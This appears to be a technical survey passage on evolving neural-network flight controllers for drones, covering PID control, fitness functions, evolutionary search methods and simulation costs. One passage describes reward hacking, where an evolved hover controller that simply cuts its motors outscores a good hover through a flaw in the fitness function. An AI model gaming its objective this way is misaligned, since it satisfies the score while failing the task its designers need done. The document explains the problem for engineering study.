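# Evolved neural controllers for drones: how they are trained, how they fail and what can be verified

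## What an evolved neural controller is

An evolved neural controller is a neural network that steers a vehicle and whose settings come from repeated variation and selection, usually in a simulator. Researchers have evolved such controllers for wheeled robots, walking machines, rockets and drones. The typical small drone is a quadrotor, which has four propellers on fixed mounts and no rudder or flaps, so it climbs, leans, turns and travels only by changing the speeds of its four motors. It doesn't stay level on its own, so an onboard computer has to correct it hundreds of times a second. The controller is the program that makes those corrections by turning sensor readings into motor commands. People who train neural networks also call it a policy.

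### One control cycle of a quadrotor

A quadrotor is hovering two metres above the ground when a gust pushes it sideways. In PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, the correction starts at the inertial measurement unit, a sensor for rotation and acceleration. Most PX4 drivers for this sensor sample it 1,000 times a second and publish a reading 250 times a second. An estimator combines these readings with those of the other sensors to estimate the aircraft's state, which consists of its position, velocity, attitude (which way it leans and points) and rate of rotation.

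The autopilot then compares that state with a setpoint, the state the aircraft should be in. PX4's *Controller Diagrams* show this comparison as a chain of nested loops. The outermost loop turns the error in position into a desired velocity. The error in velocity gives a desired acceleration, which the software converts into a thrust and an attitude. The error in attitude gives a desired rate of rotation, and the error in that rate gives a torque. A mixer then converts the thrust and torque into four motor commands and keeps each within the motor's limits. The motors change speed, the aircraft leans into the gust, the sensors register the lean, and the cycle repeats. ArduPilot's *Copter Attitude Control*, which documents another autopilot, puts the rate at 400 updates a second on a common flight board.

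Some of these loops multiply the error by a single number. The others are PID controllers (proportional, integral, derivative), the usual hand-tuned design. For the innermost loop, let e be the error: the rotation rate the aircraft should have, minus the rate its gyroscope measures. The command u is then

u = P · e + I · ∫ e dt + D · de/dt

where P, I and D are three fixed numbers, the gains. The P term pushes back in proportion to the present error. PX4's *Multicopter PID Tuning Guide (Manual/Advanced)* describes what a pilot sees when it is wrong: a sluggish aircraft if P is too low, fast oscillations if it is too high. The I term adds up past error and so removes a steady offset, such as a slow drift back from a 45-degree lean, though too much of it produces slow oscillations. The D term damps the motion before it overshoots. It also amplifies sensor noise, and a pilot who sets it too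 high gets twitching, hot motors. (PX4 computes the D term from the measured rate alone, because a sudden change of setpoint would otherwise jolt the motors.)

The guide advises raising the gains by 20 to 30% at a time, landing before every change, and settling P and D before I. Roll, pitch and yaw each have their own three gains, so the innermost loop has nine, and each causes a symptom that a person can recognise in flight when it is set badly.

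### The same job with 3,236 numbers

A neural network can replace one of these loops or all of them. In *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers*, Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues (2025) replaced the whole chain, including the mixer, on a 1.2 kg quadrotor. According to the module's PX4 documentation, *Neural Networks*, the network takes 15 numbers as input: three for position error, six for attitude, three for velocity and three for rotation rate. It outputs a force for each of the four motors.

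Between input and output the numbers pass through layers. One layer computes

h = f(Wx + b)

Here x is the list of numbers coming in, W is a table of weights with one entry for each connection, b is a list of constants called biases, and f is a simple nonlinear function. In this network f leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Each unit in the layer therefore takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and clips the result. The full network stacks three such steps:

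h₁ = f(W₁x + b₁), h₂ = f(W₂h₁ + b₂), y = g(W₃h₂ + b₃)

with 64 units in the first layer, 32 in the second, four outputs in y, and g as the output function. With a bias on every unit that comes to 1,024 + 2,080 + 132 = 3,236 numbers. The arithmetic is light: Hegre and colleagues measured about 93 millionths of a second per pass on the drone's own microcontroller.

If W now stands for all 3,236 numbers in one list, the network is a function y = F(x, W), in the notation of the textbook *Neuroevolution* (Risi, Tang and colleagues, 2025). Once W is fixed, the same state always produces the same four motor commands. The program contains only the weights, with no rule about gusts or lean angles that an engineer could look up. Unlike a badly set PID gain, a single bad weight rarely causes a recognizable symptom of its own. Some networks are recurrent, which means they feed part of their earlier activity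 back in as input. Their response depends on what happened a moment ago as well as on the present state, but the weights still determine how they respond to both.

Hegre and colleagues trained their network with reinforcement learning rather than evolving it. An evolved network of the same shape would have the same formula with different numbers, so a mathematical method for checking one kind can in principle check the other.

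### Three ways to choose the numbers

Setting numbers by hand works for nine gains. For 3,236 weights it is hopeless, and engineers let an algorithm do the searching.

Engineers train most neural networks by following gradients. They write down a loss, a formula for how wrong the output is. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates, for every weight at once, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. This is very efficient, but it requires a known right answer for each input. Nobody has a list of the right motor commands for a drone in a gust, unless the aim is only to copy an existing controller.

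Reinforcement learning trains a controller without being given the correct commands. The controller flies, usually in simulation, and receives a reward at each step. The algorithm adjusts the weights so that commands that led to more reward become more likely. Hegre and colleagues based the reward on errors in position and orientation, speed, rotation, large motor commands and abrupt changes of command.

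An evolutionary algorithm treats the list of weights as a genome. It scores many complete lists by flying a drone with each one, copies the better lists with random changes, and repeats. It does not determine why a list scored well. Applying evolutionary algorithms to neural networks is called neuroevolution.

*Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) is a rare side-by-side comparison of these routes, on a ground vehicle. It tests a search over a single output gain, an evolutionary search over all 253 weights of a small steering network, reinforcement learning, and a newer method in which large language models write the weights directly. The evolutionary runs had 25 or 1,000 evaluations each, while one of the reinforcement-learning controllers took 20 million simulation steps. These figures are not directly comparable, because one evaluation is a whole drive and contains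 many steps. Confusing the two units is a common source of error in comparisons between the methods.

Evolution is useful when the only feedback available is a score. As Risi and colleagues explain, the search needs no derivatives, so the score can be anything a computer can calculate at the end of a flight, such as whether the aircraft survived, whether it won or how much battery was left. The search doesn't need access to the simulator's inner workings, and the network can contain parts that have no useful derivative, such as units that switch abruptly on and off.

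Like evolution, reinforcement learning does not need a differentiable simulator, because it estimates its gradients from trial flights. But when the score arrives only at the end of a flight, it has difficulty working out which of several thousand motor commands produced that score. Where gradients are available, methods that ignore them can perform worse. Risi and colleagues report a single-run test on handwritten digits in which a gradient method classified 98.9% of unseen digits correctly, compared with 98.1% for the best evolutionary method and 82.4% for a simple genetic algorithm.

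### Simulators, scores and the ways they mislead

A simulator is a program that computes how the aircraft would move. Hegre and colleagues weighed their quadrotor's airframe, estimated its inertia from a design drawing and calculated its thrust from motor speeds in hover. A simulator built on those figures replaced the real aircraft during training. Evolution relies heavily on simulators because it needs so many trials. Doncieux and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary robotics*, estimate that time and wear realistically limit a physical robot to a few hundred evaluations.

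The fitness function is the formula that scores a candidate and so decides which candidates the algorithm copies. Suppose a quadrotor starts at its target point, two metres up, and should stay there for ten seconds. A natural choice is

F = −(d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T)

where d is the distance from the target in metres, measured 100 times a second, and T is the last step of the trial. A perfect hover scores zero. A very good one, five centimetres off throughout, scores −50.

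Now suppose the trial ends when the aircraft touches the ground. A controller that cuts the motors falls two metres in about 0.64 seconds, and its distances add up to roughly 43. It scores −43, which beats the very good hover. This is an exploit, meaning behaviour that scores well through a flaw in the simulator, the test rig or the fitness function, without doing the task. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, uses the term reward hacking for cases where the fitness function is at fault, and remarks that nearly everyone who works with evolutionary algorithms has met them. A large penalty for touching the ground fixes this example, but the engineer has to think of adding it.

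The reality gap is the difference between how a controller performs in simulation and on the real vehicle. The quadrotor of Hegre and colleagues followed its path about equally well in both, but its motor commands differed more between the two than its position did. Hegre and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate estimates of how quickly the motors respond. Such a gap is harmless on a gentle square path but might not be in a hard manoeuvre. Evolution tends to make the problem worse because, according to Doncieux and colleagues, a blind search for high scores is likely to exploit every inaccuracy in the simulator.

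Verification means showing, by proof or by test, that a system meets a stated requirement. For the hovering drone, a requirement might be that the aircraft never comes within half a metre of the ground, from any start within one metre of the target and in any steady wind up to eight metres a second. A high fitness score does not establish this, because the score averages or sums over only the flights that took place, while the requirement covers every start and every wind in the range. Lehman warns that simulations may never produce the rare dangerous cases that a deployed machine later encounters.

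### Flying, avoiding and recognising

Reports of "evolved drones" run together at least three learning problems, and success at one says little about the others.

The problem described so far is flying the aircraft. The inputs are a dozen or so numbers, the physics stays much the same from one trial to the next, and the effect of a bad command shows within a fraction of a second. Evolution has worked fairly well on this problem. Risi and colleagues describe a network that kept a simulated rocket without fins straight only by throttling its four engines, a controller that would be hard to design by hand. It performed poorly when the rocket's parameters or the conditions changed.

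Avoiding a collision or a pursuer mostly means deciding where to go, so the network can output a direction or a velocity and leave ordinary PID loops to follow it. Feedback is scarcer, because the outcome may be a single bit at the end of the chase, caught or not caught. When the pursuer adapts too, the score also depends on the pursuer's skill, so a high score against a weak one means very little.

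Recognising an object, such as a vehicle in a camera image, does not involve flying. The network takes in thousands of pixels and outputs a label. People can supply the correct label for each training image, so the task suits gradient-based training, and the digit results above suggest that evolution would do worse at it.

### Where the field came from

Alan Turing suggested in the 1950s that mutation and selection might produce intelligent machines too difficult for a person to design. The first papers on evolving neural networks came out at the end of the 1980s, and evolutionary robotics followed in the early 1990s. *Explorations in Evolutionary Robotics*, by Cliff, Harvey and Husbands, gave the field its founding argument, that robots that interact with the world in sophisticated ways need complex control systems, which were likely to become prohibitively difficult to design by hand. Dario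 Floreano and Francesco Mondada soon evolved a network directly on a miniature wheeled robot, which became able to navigate back to its battery charger. In 2002 Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published NEAT, a method that evolves a network's wiring along with its weights. According to *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026), interest revived in 2017 when Tim Salimans and colleagues showed that evolution strategies could match reinforcement learning on standard benchmarks.

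Neural networks came to aircraft by a different route. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) dates the start to the early 1990s, when flight-control engineers began using neural networks to adapt to unexpected faults. A large NASA and Boeing programme ran from 1999 to 2009 and included test flights on a modified F-15B fighter. In the later flights, the network adjusted its weights in the air to compensate for damage and faults. It improved pitch control under simulated structural damage, but results with faulty control surfaces were mixed and included occasional roll oscillations. For small drones, PX4's *Neural Network Control* now lists two neural modes, both marked experimental and neither produced by evolution. One is a reinforcement-learning network that works on different quadrotors without retraining, and the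 other is the module from Hegre and colleagues.

### What different kinds of evidence can answer

The case for or against evolved controllers draws on different kinds of evidence. Simulation experiments can show whether the search finds a working controller and whether reinforcement learning would have found a better one for the same effort. Only flights on real aircraft show whether the result survives the reality gap. Case reports of exploits show that a failure can happen, but not how often; Doncieux and colleagues say that a result seen once proves only that "it is possible to obtain this result". A proof can cover every state in a stated range, but it applies to a mathematical model of the aircraft and is only as good as that model. Testing uses the simulator or the aircraft itself and can put an upper limit on how often failures occur in conditions like those sampled. The record of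 deployed aircraft shows what operators actually fly, and the approval rules show what a regulator would want to see before an evolved network controlled the motors.

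## How the evolutionary search works, step by step

Landing a drone vertically is a simple enough task to show a search from start to finish. *Evolved Neuromorphic Control for High Speed Divergence-based Landings of MAVs* (Hagenaars, Paredes-Vallés and colleagues, 2020) describes neural networks evolved to land a micro air vehicle (MAV), a small drone, using a camera that points straight down. The network controls only the thrust and is not given the drone's height or speed. The group, based mainly at Delft University of Technology, ran the search in simulation and then flew selected networks on a Parrot Bebop 2, a small commercial quadrotor.

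### The landing task

As a drone descends, the image of the ground expands. The rate of expansion is the divergence of the optical flow, optical flow being the pattern of motion across the image. Over flat ground it equals

D = V / h

where V is the speed of descent and h the height. A drone 4 metres up and descending at 2 metres a second has a divergence of 0.5 per second, and at that speed it would touch down in 1/D = 2 seconds. A drone at 2 metres descending at 1 metre a second has exactly the same divergence, so one reading reveals neither height nor speed. The network receives an estimate of D and of how D is changing.

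The simulator moves the drone with three update rules:

h(t) = h(t−Δt) + Δt · v(t−Δt)

v(t) = v(t−Δt) + Δt · T(t−Δt) + W(t)

T(t) = T(t−Δt) + Δt · (g · T_set − T(t−Δt)) / (Δt + τ)

Here v is the upward velocity, W is a random gust, and T is the net acceleration from the rotors and gravity, which is zero in a hover. T_set is the network's command, between −0.8g and 0.5g, where g is gravitational acceleration, and τ is the motor lag.

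Suppose Δt is 0.025 seconds, τ is 0.015 seconds and there is no wind. The drone is 4 metres up, descending steadily at 2 metres a second, when the network commands 0.4 g, or 3.92 m/s². In the first step the motors close 0.025/0.040, or 62.5%, of the gap between T and the command, so T rises to 2.45 m/s². The speed does not change until the second step, when it drops to 1.94 metres a second at a height of 3.90 metres. Because of this delay, which a controller has to allow for, the divergence rises to 0.506 in the first step before falling to 0.497 in the second.

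These rules leave out nearly everything about real flight, so Hagenaars and colleagues varied the simulator between trials, a technique called domain randomisation. Each landing has its own sensor delay (one to four steps), sensor noise, motor lag (5 to 40 milliseconds) and time step. On up to a fifth of the steps, the divergence reading fails to update and the network receives the old one.

### The network and its genome

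The controller is a spiking neural network, whose units send brief pulses instead of continuous values. Each unit has a potential u that leaks away and builds up with input:

u(t) = τ_u · u(t−Δt) + α_u · i(t)

where i is the weighted input, τ_u the share of the old potential that remains after a step, and α_u a scaling factor. When u passes a threshold θ, the unit emits a spike and u returns to zero. Take the study's starting values, τ_u = 0.8, α_u = 0.2 and θ = 0.2, and a connection of weight 0.60 that carries a divergence of 0.5. The input is 0.30, and u climbs through 0.060, 0.108, 0.146 and 0.177 to 0.202, so the unit fires on the fifth step. (The hidden units also adjust their thresholds to their recent firing, which this sum ignores.)

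Four input units carry the positive and negative parts of the two measurements. They feed at most 20 hidden units, which feed one output unit. A running trace of the output spikes sets the thrust. Each spike raises the thrust command, which then decays towards −0.8 g. A fully connected network with 20 hidden units has 4 × 20 + 20 = 100 weights. The genome consists of these weights and the units' decay factors, scaling factors and thresholds. Hagenaars and colleagues considered evolution the most promising way to train such a network, because spikes are all or nothing and gradient methods work poorly with them.

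### One generation

The search starts with 100 networks whose weights are random numbers between 0 and 1. Each network makes four simulated landings, from 2, 4, 6 and 8 metres. A landing ends when the drone comes within 5 centimetres of the ground, climbs 5 metres above its starting point, or has flown for 30 seconds.

The simulator then records four numbers, all of which should be small: the time to land, the final height, the final vertical speed, and the total rate of spikes in the network. It averages them over the four landings and adds a penalty for networks that fail to land. The spike rate is included because chips built for spiking networks use energy for each spike. The 20-unit network that the group selected fired 71 times a second in total, compared with 201 for one evolved without the spike-rate objective.

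Next the algorithm makes offspring by copying networks and mutating them, with a mutation probability of 0.3. Mutation replaces a weight w with a number drawn uniformly between −w − 0.05 and 2w + 0.05, so a weight of 0.60 becomes a number between −0.65 and 1.25. This range is centred on w/2, so mutation pulls weights towards zero on average, which probably helps to keep the spike rate down. Thresholds and decay factors change by up to a third and scaling factors by up to two thirds, within fixed limits.

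Parents and offspring fly in the same four randomised environments, and the algorithm selects the next population from both groups. The simulator then draws new environments, and the cycle repeats for 400 generations. Hagenaars and colleagues ran the search four times from different random populations and pooled the results.

### Selection by hand

Each network has four scores, so the search compares networks by Pareto dominance. One network dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The networks that no other network dominates form the Pareto front.

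This example uses invented numbers, three parents (A, B and C) and only two objectives. Parent B has the connection of weight 0.60 described above, which mutation changes to 0.95 in its child, B′. The same divergence now supplies the hidden unit with 0.475 instead of 0.30, so the unit fires on the third step instead of the fifth. Suppose the earlier spikes make the drone brake harder near the ground, so that B′ takes as long as B but touches down more gently. A and C also have one child each.

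| Candidate | Landing time (s) | Touchdown speed (m/s) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1 |
| A′ | 3.4 | 1.3 | 2 |
| B | 4.0 | 0.8 | 2 |
| B′ | 4.0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 5.5 | 0.9 | 3 |
| C′ | 6.0 | 0.3 | 1 |

B′ dominates B because it has the same time and a better speed. Neither A nor B′ dominates the other, because A has the better time but B′ has the better speed. The study used NSGA-II, a selection method that Kalyanmoy Deb and colleagues published in 2002. It gives rank 1 to the Pareto front, removes those candidates, gives rank 2 to the front of what remains, and so on. It then fills the next population in rank order, starting with rank 1. With three places to fill, A, B′ and C′ survive.

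If there isn't room for a whole rank, NSGA-II first keeps the two ends of the front, then the candidates whose neighbours on the front are farthest away. With only two places, it would keep A and C′ and discard B′, which most pilots would have picked. This matters little in a population of 100, which has room for the middle of the front. NSGA-II keeps a spread of trade-offs, so somebody still has to choose one network to fly. Hagenaars and colleagues chose theirs from the final front.

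### Adding the scores together

The older and simpler approach is to combine the objectives into one fitness function. For the candidates above, let the score be landing time plus k times touchdown speed, where lower is better. A has the lowest score if k is below about 1.4, B′ if k is between 1.4 and 10, and C′ if k is above 10. The engineer must therefore decide how many seconds of landing time a 1 m/s reduction in touchdown speed is worth before knowing what trade-offs are available.

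O'Connor, Lorentzen and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Neural Controllers for Xpilot-AI Racing Using Neuroevolution of Augmenting Topologies*, give a typical formula. Their networks steer a spaceship round a walled track in a two-dimensional game, and a candidate scores

C^1.1 + min(B, 50) + (T + 75)^1.2

where C is the percentage of the lap completed, B is a bonus for speed, and T is the number of seconds by which the lap beats a target time. The last term counts only if the ship finishes. Completing the lap gives 158 points from the first term. Finishing at exactly the target time adds another 178, and each second saved after that is worth only about 3. A ship therefore gains far more from finishing at all than from finishing fast, and the 50-point cap stops a reckless one from making up the difference with speed.

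Such formulas can have many terms. Howard and Elfes (2019), in *A Staged Approach to Evolving Real-world UAV Controllers*, scored a hovering drone 250 times a second on the sum of eight terms, covering tilt, horizontal and vertical speed, height, heading, position, rates of rotation and controller limits. Each added term must be weighted against the others, and a badly chosen weight can reward the wrong behaviour, such as cutting the motors in the earlier hovering example.

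### Crossover, and why the landing study left it out

Many evolutionary algorithms also use crossover, which builds a child from parts of two parents. Crossover works best when parts of the genome are useful on their own and remain useful in a different genome. Hagenaars and colleagues omitted crossover because neural networks often lack such parts and because of the permutation problem.

Two landing networks can behave identically but store their hidden units in different orders. For example, each might have one unit, P, that responds to a fast approach and another, Q, that responds to a sudden change. The first network stores them in the order P, Q and the second in the order Q, P. A child that takes its first unit from the first parent and its second unit from the second parent gets two copies of P and no Q. Twenty hidden units can be arranged in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders, so two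 good networks will rarely have their units in the same order by chance.

### Differential evolution

Crossover causes no such trouble when each position in the genome has a fixed meaning. Howard and Elfes evolved the 18 gains of a drone's PID controllers, where the proportional gain for roll is always the same entry in the list. They used differential evolution, which takes its mutations from differences between existing candidates. For each parent p it picks three other candidates at random and computes a donor

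v = r₃ + F · (r₁ − r₂)

where F is a number between 0 and 2. If the three roll gains are r₁ = 4.0, r₂ = 3.0 and r₃ = 5.0, and F is 0.8, the donor's roll gain is 5.8. The child then takes each gain from the donor with probability CR and from the parent otherwise, with at least one gain always coming from the donor. It replaces its parent only if it scores higher.

This makes the step size largely self-adjusting. Early on, the candidates differ widely, so the steps are long. As the population closes in on a good region, the differences and the steps shrink. F and CR still need values. *On Self-Adaptive Mutation Restarts for Evolutionary Robotics with Real Rotorcraft* (Howard, 2017) describes an algorithm in which each child inherits its parent's F and CR, multiplied by a random factor. If a parent goes five generations without producing a better child, the algorithm draws new values for both.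 Without these restarts, some runs got stuck with poor gains and with F and CR values that could not improve them.

### Evolution strategies

An evolution strategy in its modern form keeps a single list of weights θ and a cloud of random variations around it. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, draw n lists of normally distributed noise ε₁ … εₙ, fly a network with weights θ + σεᵢ for each, and combine the scores F into

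g ≈ (1 / nσ) · Σ F(θ + σεᵢ) · εᵢ

The number σ sets the size of the noise. The new weights are θ + αg, where α is the step size. This update moves θ towards variations that scored well and away from those that scored badly.

The sum is an estimate of a gradient, and computing it requires no differentiation. In an example with a single weight, θ = 1, the score is −(θ − 2)², which is highest at θ = 2. With σ = 0.1 and noise values of +1 and −1, the scores are −0.81 at θ = 1.1 and −1.21 at θ = 0.9. The estimate is (−0.81 + 1.21) / (2 × 0.1) = 2, which equals the true slope. Testing each piece of noise with both signs is called mirrored sampling, and it cancels any part of the score that the two flights share. Salimans and colleagues also replace raw scores with ranks so that one outlier can't dominate the update.

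Strictly speaking, g is the slope of F averaged over the cloud, not of F itself. The averaging smooths out jumps in the score, so the method can handle spikes, crashes and other discontinuities. It also favours weights that still work when changed slightly over weights that are excellent but fragile.

Salimans and colleagues expect the evolution strategy to have its biggest advantage over reinforcement learning on long flights. A simple reinforcement-learning estimate adds up a term for every action, so its variance grows nearly in proportion to the number of time steps. The evolution strategy perturbs the weights once per flight, so the corresponding part of its variance does not depend on the flight's length. Reinforcement learning can reduce its variance, for example by giving distant rewards less weight, but such methods distort the estimate when actions have long-lasting effects.

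The method is also easy to run on many computers at once. If they all start with the same random seeds, each can reconstruct the noise the others used, so they need to exchange only one score per flight. Salimans and colleagues ran it on up to 1,440 parallel workers.

### CMA-ES

The noise so far has been equally large in every direction, which is inefficient when weights interact. In the landing network, the scaling factor α_u multiplies the weighted input, so doubling α_u and halving all the weights into that unit leaves its behaviour unchanged. Good genomes therefore lie along a curve, and a mutation that changes only one of these numbers moves the genome off that curve.

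CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) learns the shape of such curves as it goes. As Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, sets it out, the algorithm draws λ candidates

xₖ ~ m + σ · N(0, C)

where m is the current centre, σ the overall step size, and C a covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of genome entries should vary together. The algorithm sorts the candidates by score, keeps the best μ of them (about half), and moves the centre to their weighted average:

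m ← w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_μ x_μ

with positive weights that add up to 1 and favour the better candidates. It then blends the old C with the pattern of steps that led to the survivors:

C ← (1 − c₁ − c_μ) C + c₁ p pᵀ + c_μ Σ wᵢ yᵢ yᵢᵀ

Here yᵢ is the step from the old centre to survivor i, divided by σ; p is a running record of how the centre has been moving; and c₁ and c_μ are small learning rates. If doubling one number and halving another keeps improving the score, later candidates will tend to make both changes together. The step size grows when successive moves point the same way and shrinks when they cancel out.

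The drawback of CMA-ES is the size of C, because the algorithm has to estimate every number in it from flights. C holds 5,050 different numbers for 100 weights, and would hold 5.2 million for the 3,236-weight quadrotor network in the previous section. Salimans and colleagues describe CMA-ES as extremely successful in low to medium dimension, but they did not use such a matrix for their own, much larger networks.

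### NEAT: evolving the wiring

In all these methods, the engineer fixes the network's layout in advance. NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies) instead starts with very small networks and adds units and connections by mutation. *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (Fehrman, Morra and Naumann, 2026) gives the exact operators for a variant in which the evolved network generates the connections of a larger network that steers a simulated animal.

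To add a unit, the algorithm disables a connection of weight w and replaces it with two connections that run through the new unit. The incoming connection gets weight 1 and the outgoing one gets weight w. The new unit at first passes its input on unchanged, so the network computes what it did before. Later mutations can change what the unit does.

NEAT deals with the permutation problem by giving every new connection an innovation number, a label that its descendants keep. Crossover lines up the two parents' connections by these numbers, takes matching connections from either parent, and takes the rest from the fitter parent.

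A newly added unit rarely helps at once, and established networks would quickly crowd it out. NEAT therefore sorts genomes into species and lets candidates compete mainly within their own. The distance between two genomes is

δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W

where E counts the unmatched connections that are newer than anything in the other genome, D counts the other unmatched connections, N is the number of connections in the larger genome, and W is the average difference between matching weights. Fehrman and colleagues set the coefficients to 1, 1 and 0.4 and the limit for one species to 1.0. Suppose one genome has connections 1, 2, 3 and 5, and another has 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7. Then E is 2, D is 3 and N is 5. If the matching weights differ by 0.5 on average, δ is 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.2, and the two belong to different species.

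*TensorNEAT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared NEAT, which grows its network during the search, with four genetic algorithms on simulated robots. All five did about equally well on an easy swimming task, but on a one-legged hopper NEAT scored 2,354 on average, against 1,294 for the simplest genetic algorithm. The comparison used default settings and gave the genetic algorithms a fixed four-layer network, so part of the gap may come from how well those settings suited the task rather than from growing the network.

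### Quality-diversity search

Quality-diversity algorithms search for a collection of good controllers that behave differently from one another. Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced the best known, MAP-Elites, in 2015. The engineer picks a few measurements of behaviour and divides their range into a grid. For the landing drone, these could be the top speed of descent and the height at which braking begins. After each flight, the algorithm finds the matching cell and keeps the candidate if that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring one. It picks parents from all over the grid.

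A Pareto front would discard a network that brakes early, lands slowly and touches down no more softly than other networks, but MAP-Elites would keep the best network of that kind. That network might be useful when the motors are weak, or its descendants might outperform the current best networks. However, many flights go into improving controllers that nobody will use, and the choice of measurements determines which kinds of variety the search can find.

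### Noisy scores and repeated flights

A network that happens to be tested with little wind and quick motors gets a score better than its true performance. Averaging over more landings reduces this error slowly. Four landings halve the random error of one, and 250 cut it by a factor of about 16. Selection makes the problem worse because it favours lucky scores. Suppose 100 networks are equally good and the average of four landings has a random error of 0.1 metres a second in touchdown speed. If the errors are independent, the best score in the population will be about 0.25 metres a second too good, and selection will pick the network that got it.

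Hagenaars and colleagues guard against this in three ways. All candidates in a generation fly in the same four environments, which largely evens out luck. Surviving parents fly again in the next generation's environments, so an easy set helps them only once. A hall of fame stores every candidate that no other has dominated in any generation, so that good networks aren't lost. Because the hall of fame can also preserve lucky scores, every member makes 250 new landings at the end, and the researchers compare the medians and spreads of the results.

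Each extra flight on a real aircraft takes time, and there is little point in measuring precisely how badly a controller crashes. Howard flew each set of gains for 40 seconds on a tethered six-rotor drone and repeated the flight only for sets that completed it. Howard and Elfes flew successful controllers three times, partly because the wind from an oscillating fan varied between flights.

Choosing the test cases well matters, as does repeating them. O'Connor and colleagues start each ship at two points on the track where the first turns go in opposite directions, because networks that always start in the same place tend to specialise in the first corner.

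### What a search costs

The number of simulated flights is

candidates per generation × flights per candidate × generations × runs

If the landing search makes 100 offspring in each generation and tests both parents and offspring, one run takes 200 × 4 × 400 = 320,000 landings, and four runs take 1.28 million. At five seconds per landing, one run would keep a real drone flying nonstop for 18 days. Fehrman and colleagues used 100 genomes, 15 trials each and 200 generations, or 300,000 trials per run. Halving the random error in the scores takes four times as many flights.

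Parallel simulation can make a search of this size fast. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2025) reports 200 million time steps of quadrotor training in about 30 minutes, with 4,096 simulated drones on one graphics processor (GPU). That was reinforcement learning, but an evolutionary search can use the same kind of simulator. A five-second landing is about 200 steps, so a full run of the landing search is about 64 million steps and would take roughly ten minutes at that rate.

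NEAT was slow to benefit from GPUs, because a GPU works best when it does the same arithmetic on many blocks of equal shape, and NEAT's networks differ in shape. Wang and colleagues pad every network with empty entries up to a fixed maximum (50 units and 100 connections in their tests), so that the GPU can process the whole population at once. Evolving 10,000 networks for 100 generations on a simulated running robot took 275 seconds on a GPU, compared with about 41 hours for the standard NEAT-Python library on an eight-core processor, a speed-up of 544 times. When both ran on that processor, the new software was 9 times faster on the running robot and barely faster on a hopping robot.

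Larger populations reached higher scores in the same number of generations, and usually in the same amount of time. But on the running robot, a population of 10,000 networks improved less per minute than one of 1,000, because the GPU could not process all 10,000 in parallel.

### Evolution strategies with very large populations

For large networks the noise itself becomes a burden. A layer with m outputs and n inputs has mn weights, and an ordinary evolution strategy needs another mn random numbers for every candidate. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, build the noise from two thin matrices instead:

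E = (1/√r) · A · Bᵀ

A has m rows and r columns, B has n rows and r columns, and r can be as low as 1. With r = 1, a layer with 64 inputs and 32 outputs needs 96 random numbers per candidate instead of 2,048. All candidates share the main calculation Wx, and each adds a small correction. The combined update is more complex than any one candidate's noise because it sums the noise of the whole population. The method, EGGROLL, trained billion-parameter models about a hundred times faster than a plain evolution strategy, and in one language-model experiment it ran a population of 1,048,576 on a single GPU.

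On 16 control and game tasks, using networks of three layers and 256 units, EGGROLL did better than the method of Salimans and colleagues on seven, about as well on seven and worse on two. EGGROLL's million-candidate run used about 180 times as many GPU-hours as ordinary gradient training on the same data. *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (2026) applies EGGROLL's technique to spiking networks, the kind that lands the Delft drone.

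Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, worked out how accurate such estimates are. When the score changes roughly linearly over the range of the noise, and with N pieces of noise each tested with both signs, the expected squared error of the estimated gradient, as a multiple of the squared gradient itself, is

(mn + 1 + 2(m + n + 1)/r) / N

Using r = 1 instead of full noise raises the error by only 0.098% for a layer 4,096 units wide, but by 9.5% for the 64-by-32 layer of the quadrotor network. The shortcut therefore adds more error in the small networks that fly drones, which don't need the memory it saves.

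The formula also shows why the number of weights matters. With full noise on that one layer, 2,049 pieces of noise, or 4,098 flights, still leave an error as large as the gradient. Searches make progress with fewer flights because errors partly cancel over many updates. Salimans and colleagues say task difficulty matters more than the number of weights, since a network with duplicated inputs has more weights but is no harder to train. Consistent with this, in the landing study a network with a single hidden unit produced a better Pareto front than one with 20, though Hagenaars and colleagues had also narrowed the mutations of the smaller network's neuron settings.

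Kaya and Hashemi also found a variant that could save flights. It tests each piece of noise once, instead of with both signs, and subtracts the average score of all the other candidates. For the same number of evaluations, this halved the squared error in tests on parts of language models. They haven't tried it on drones, where a pair of mirrored flights in the same wind cancels some random variation in the scores that subtracting a population average would not remove.

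Faster hardware does not make the simulator more accurate, and Howard points out that faster simulations tend to be more abstract. The three rules of the landing simulator omit drag and the disturbed air a drone meets as it descends through its own propeller wash. Hagenaars and colleagues had to add a conventional controller with two hand-set gains between the network's thrust command and the motors to fly the evolved networks.

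## Simulation experiments on flight, and comparisons with reinforcement learning

The landing network in the previous section controlled only the thrust. A controller that flies the whole aircraft has to manage tilt, heading and height together, and the first researchers who tried to evolve one found they had to split the task into parts.

### Helicopters and hand-made modules

De Nardi, Togelius and colleagues (2006), in *Evolution of Neural Networks for Helicopter Control*, wanted controllers for a flock of miniature helicopters whose exact characteristics they did not know. They evolved networks in a simulator that behaved roughly like the real machine, trying several network layouts and orders of training. Two of the approaches produced very competitive controllers. Success seemed to require dividing the network into modules and the task into incremental steps.

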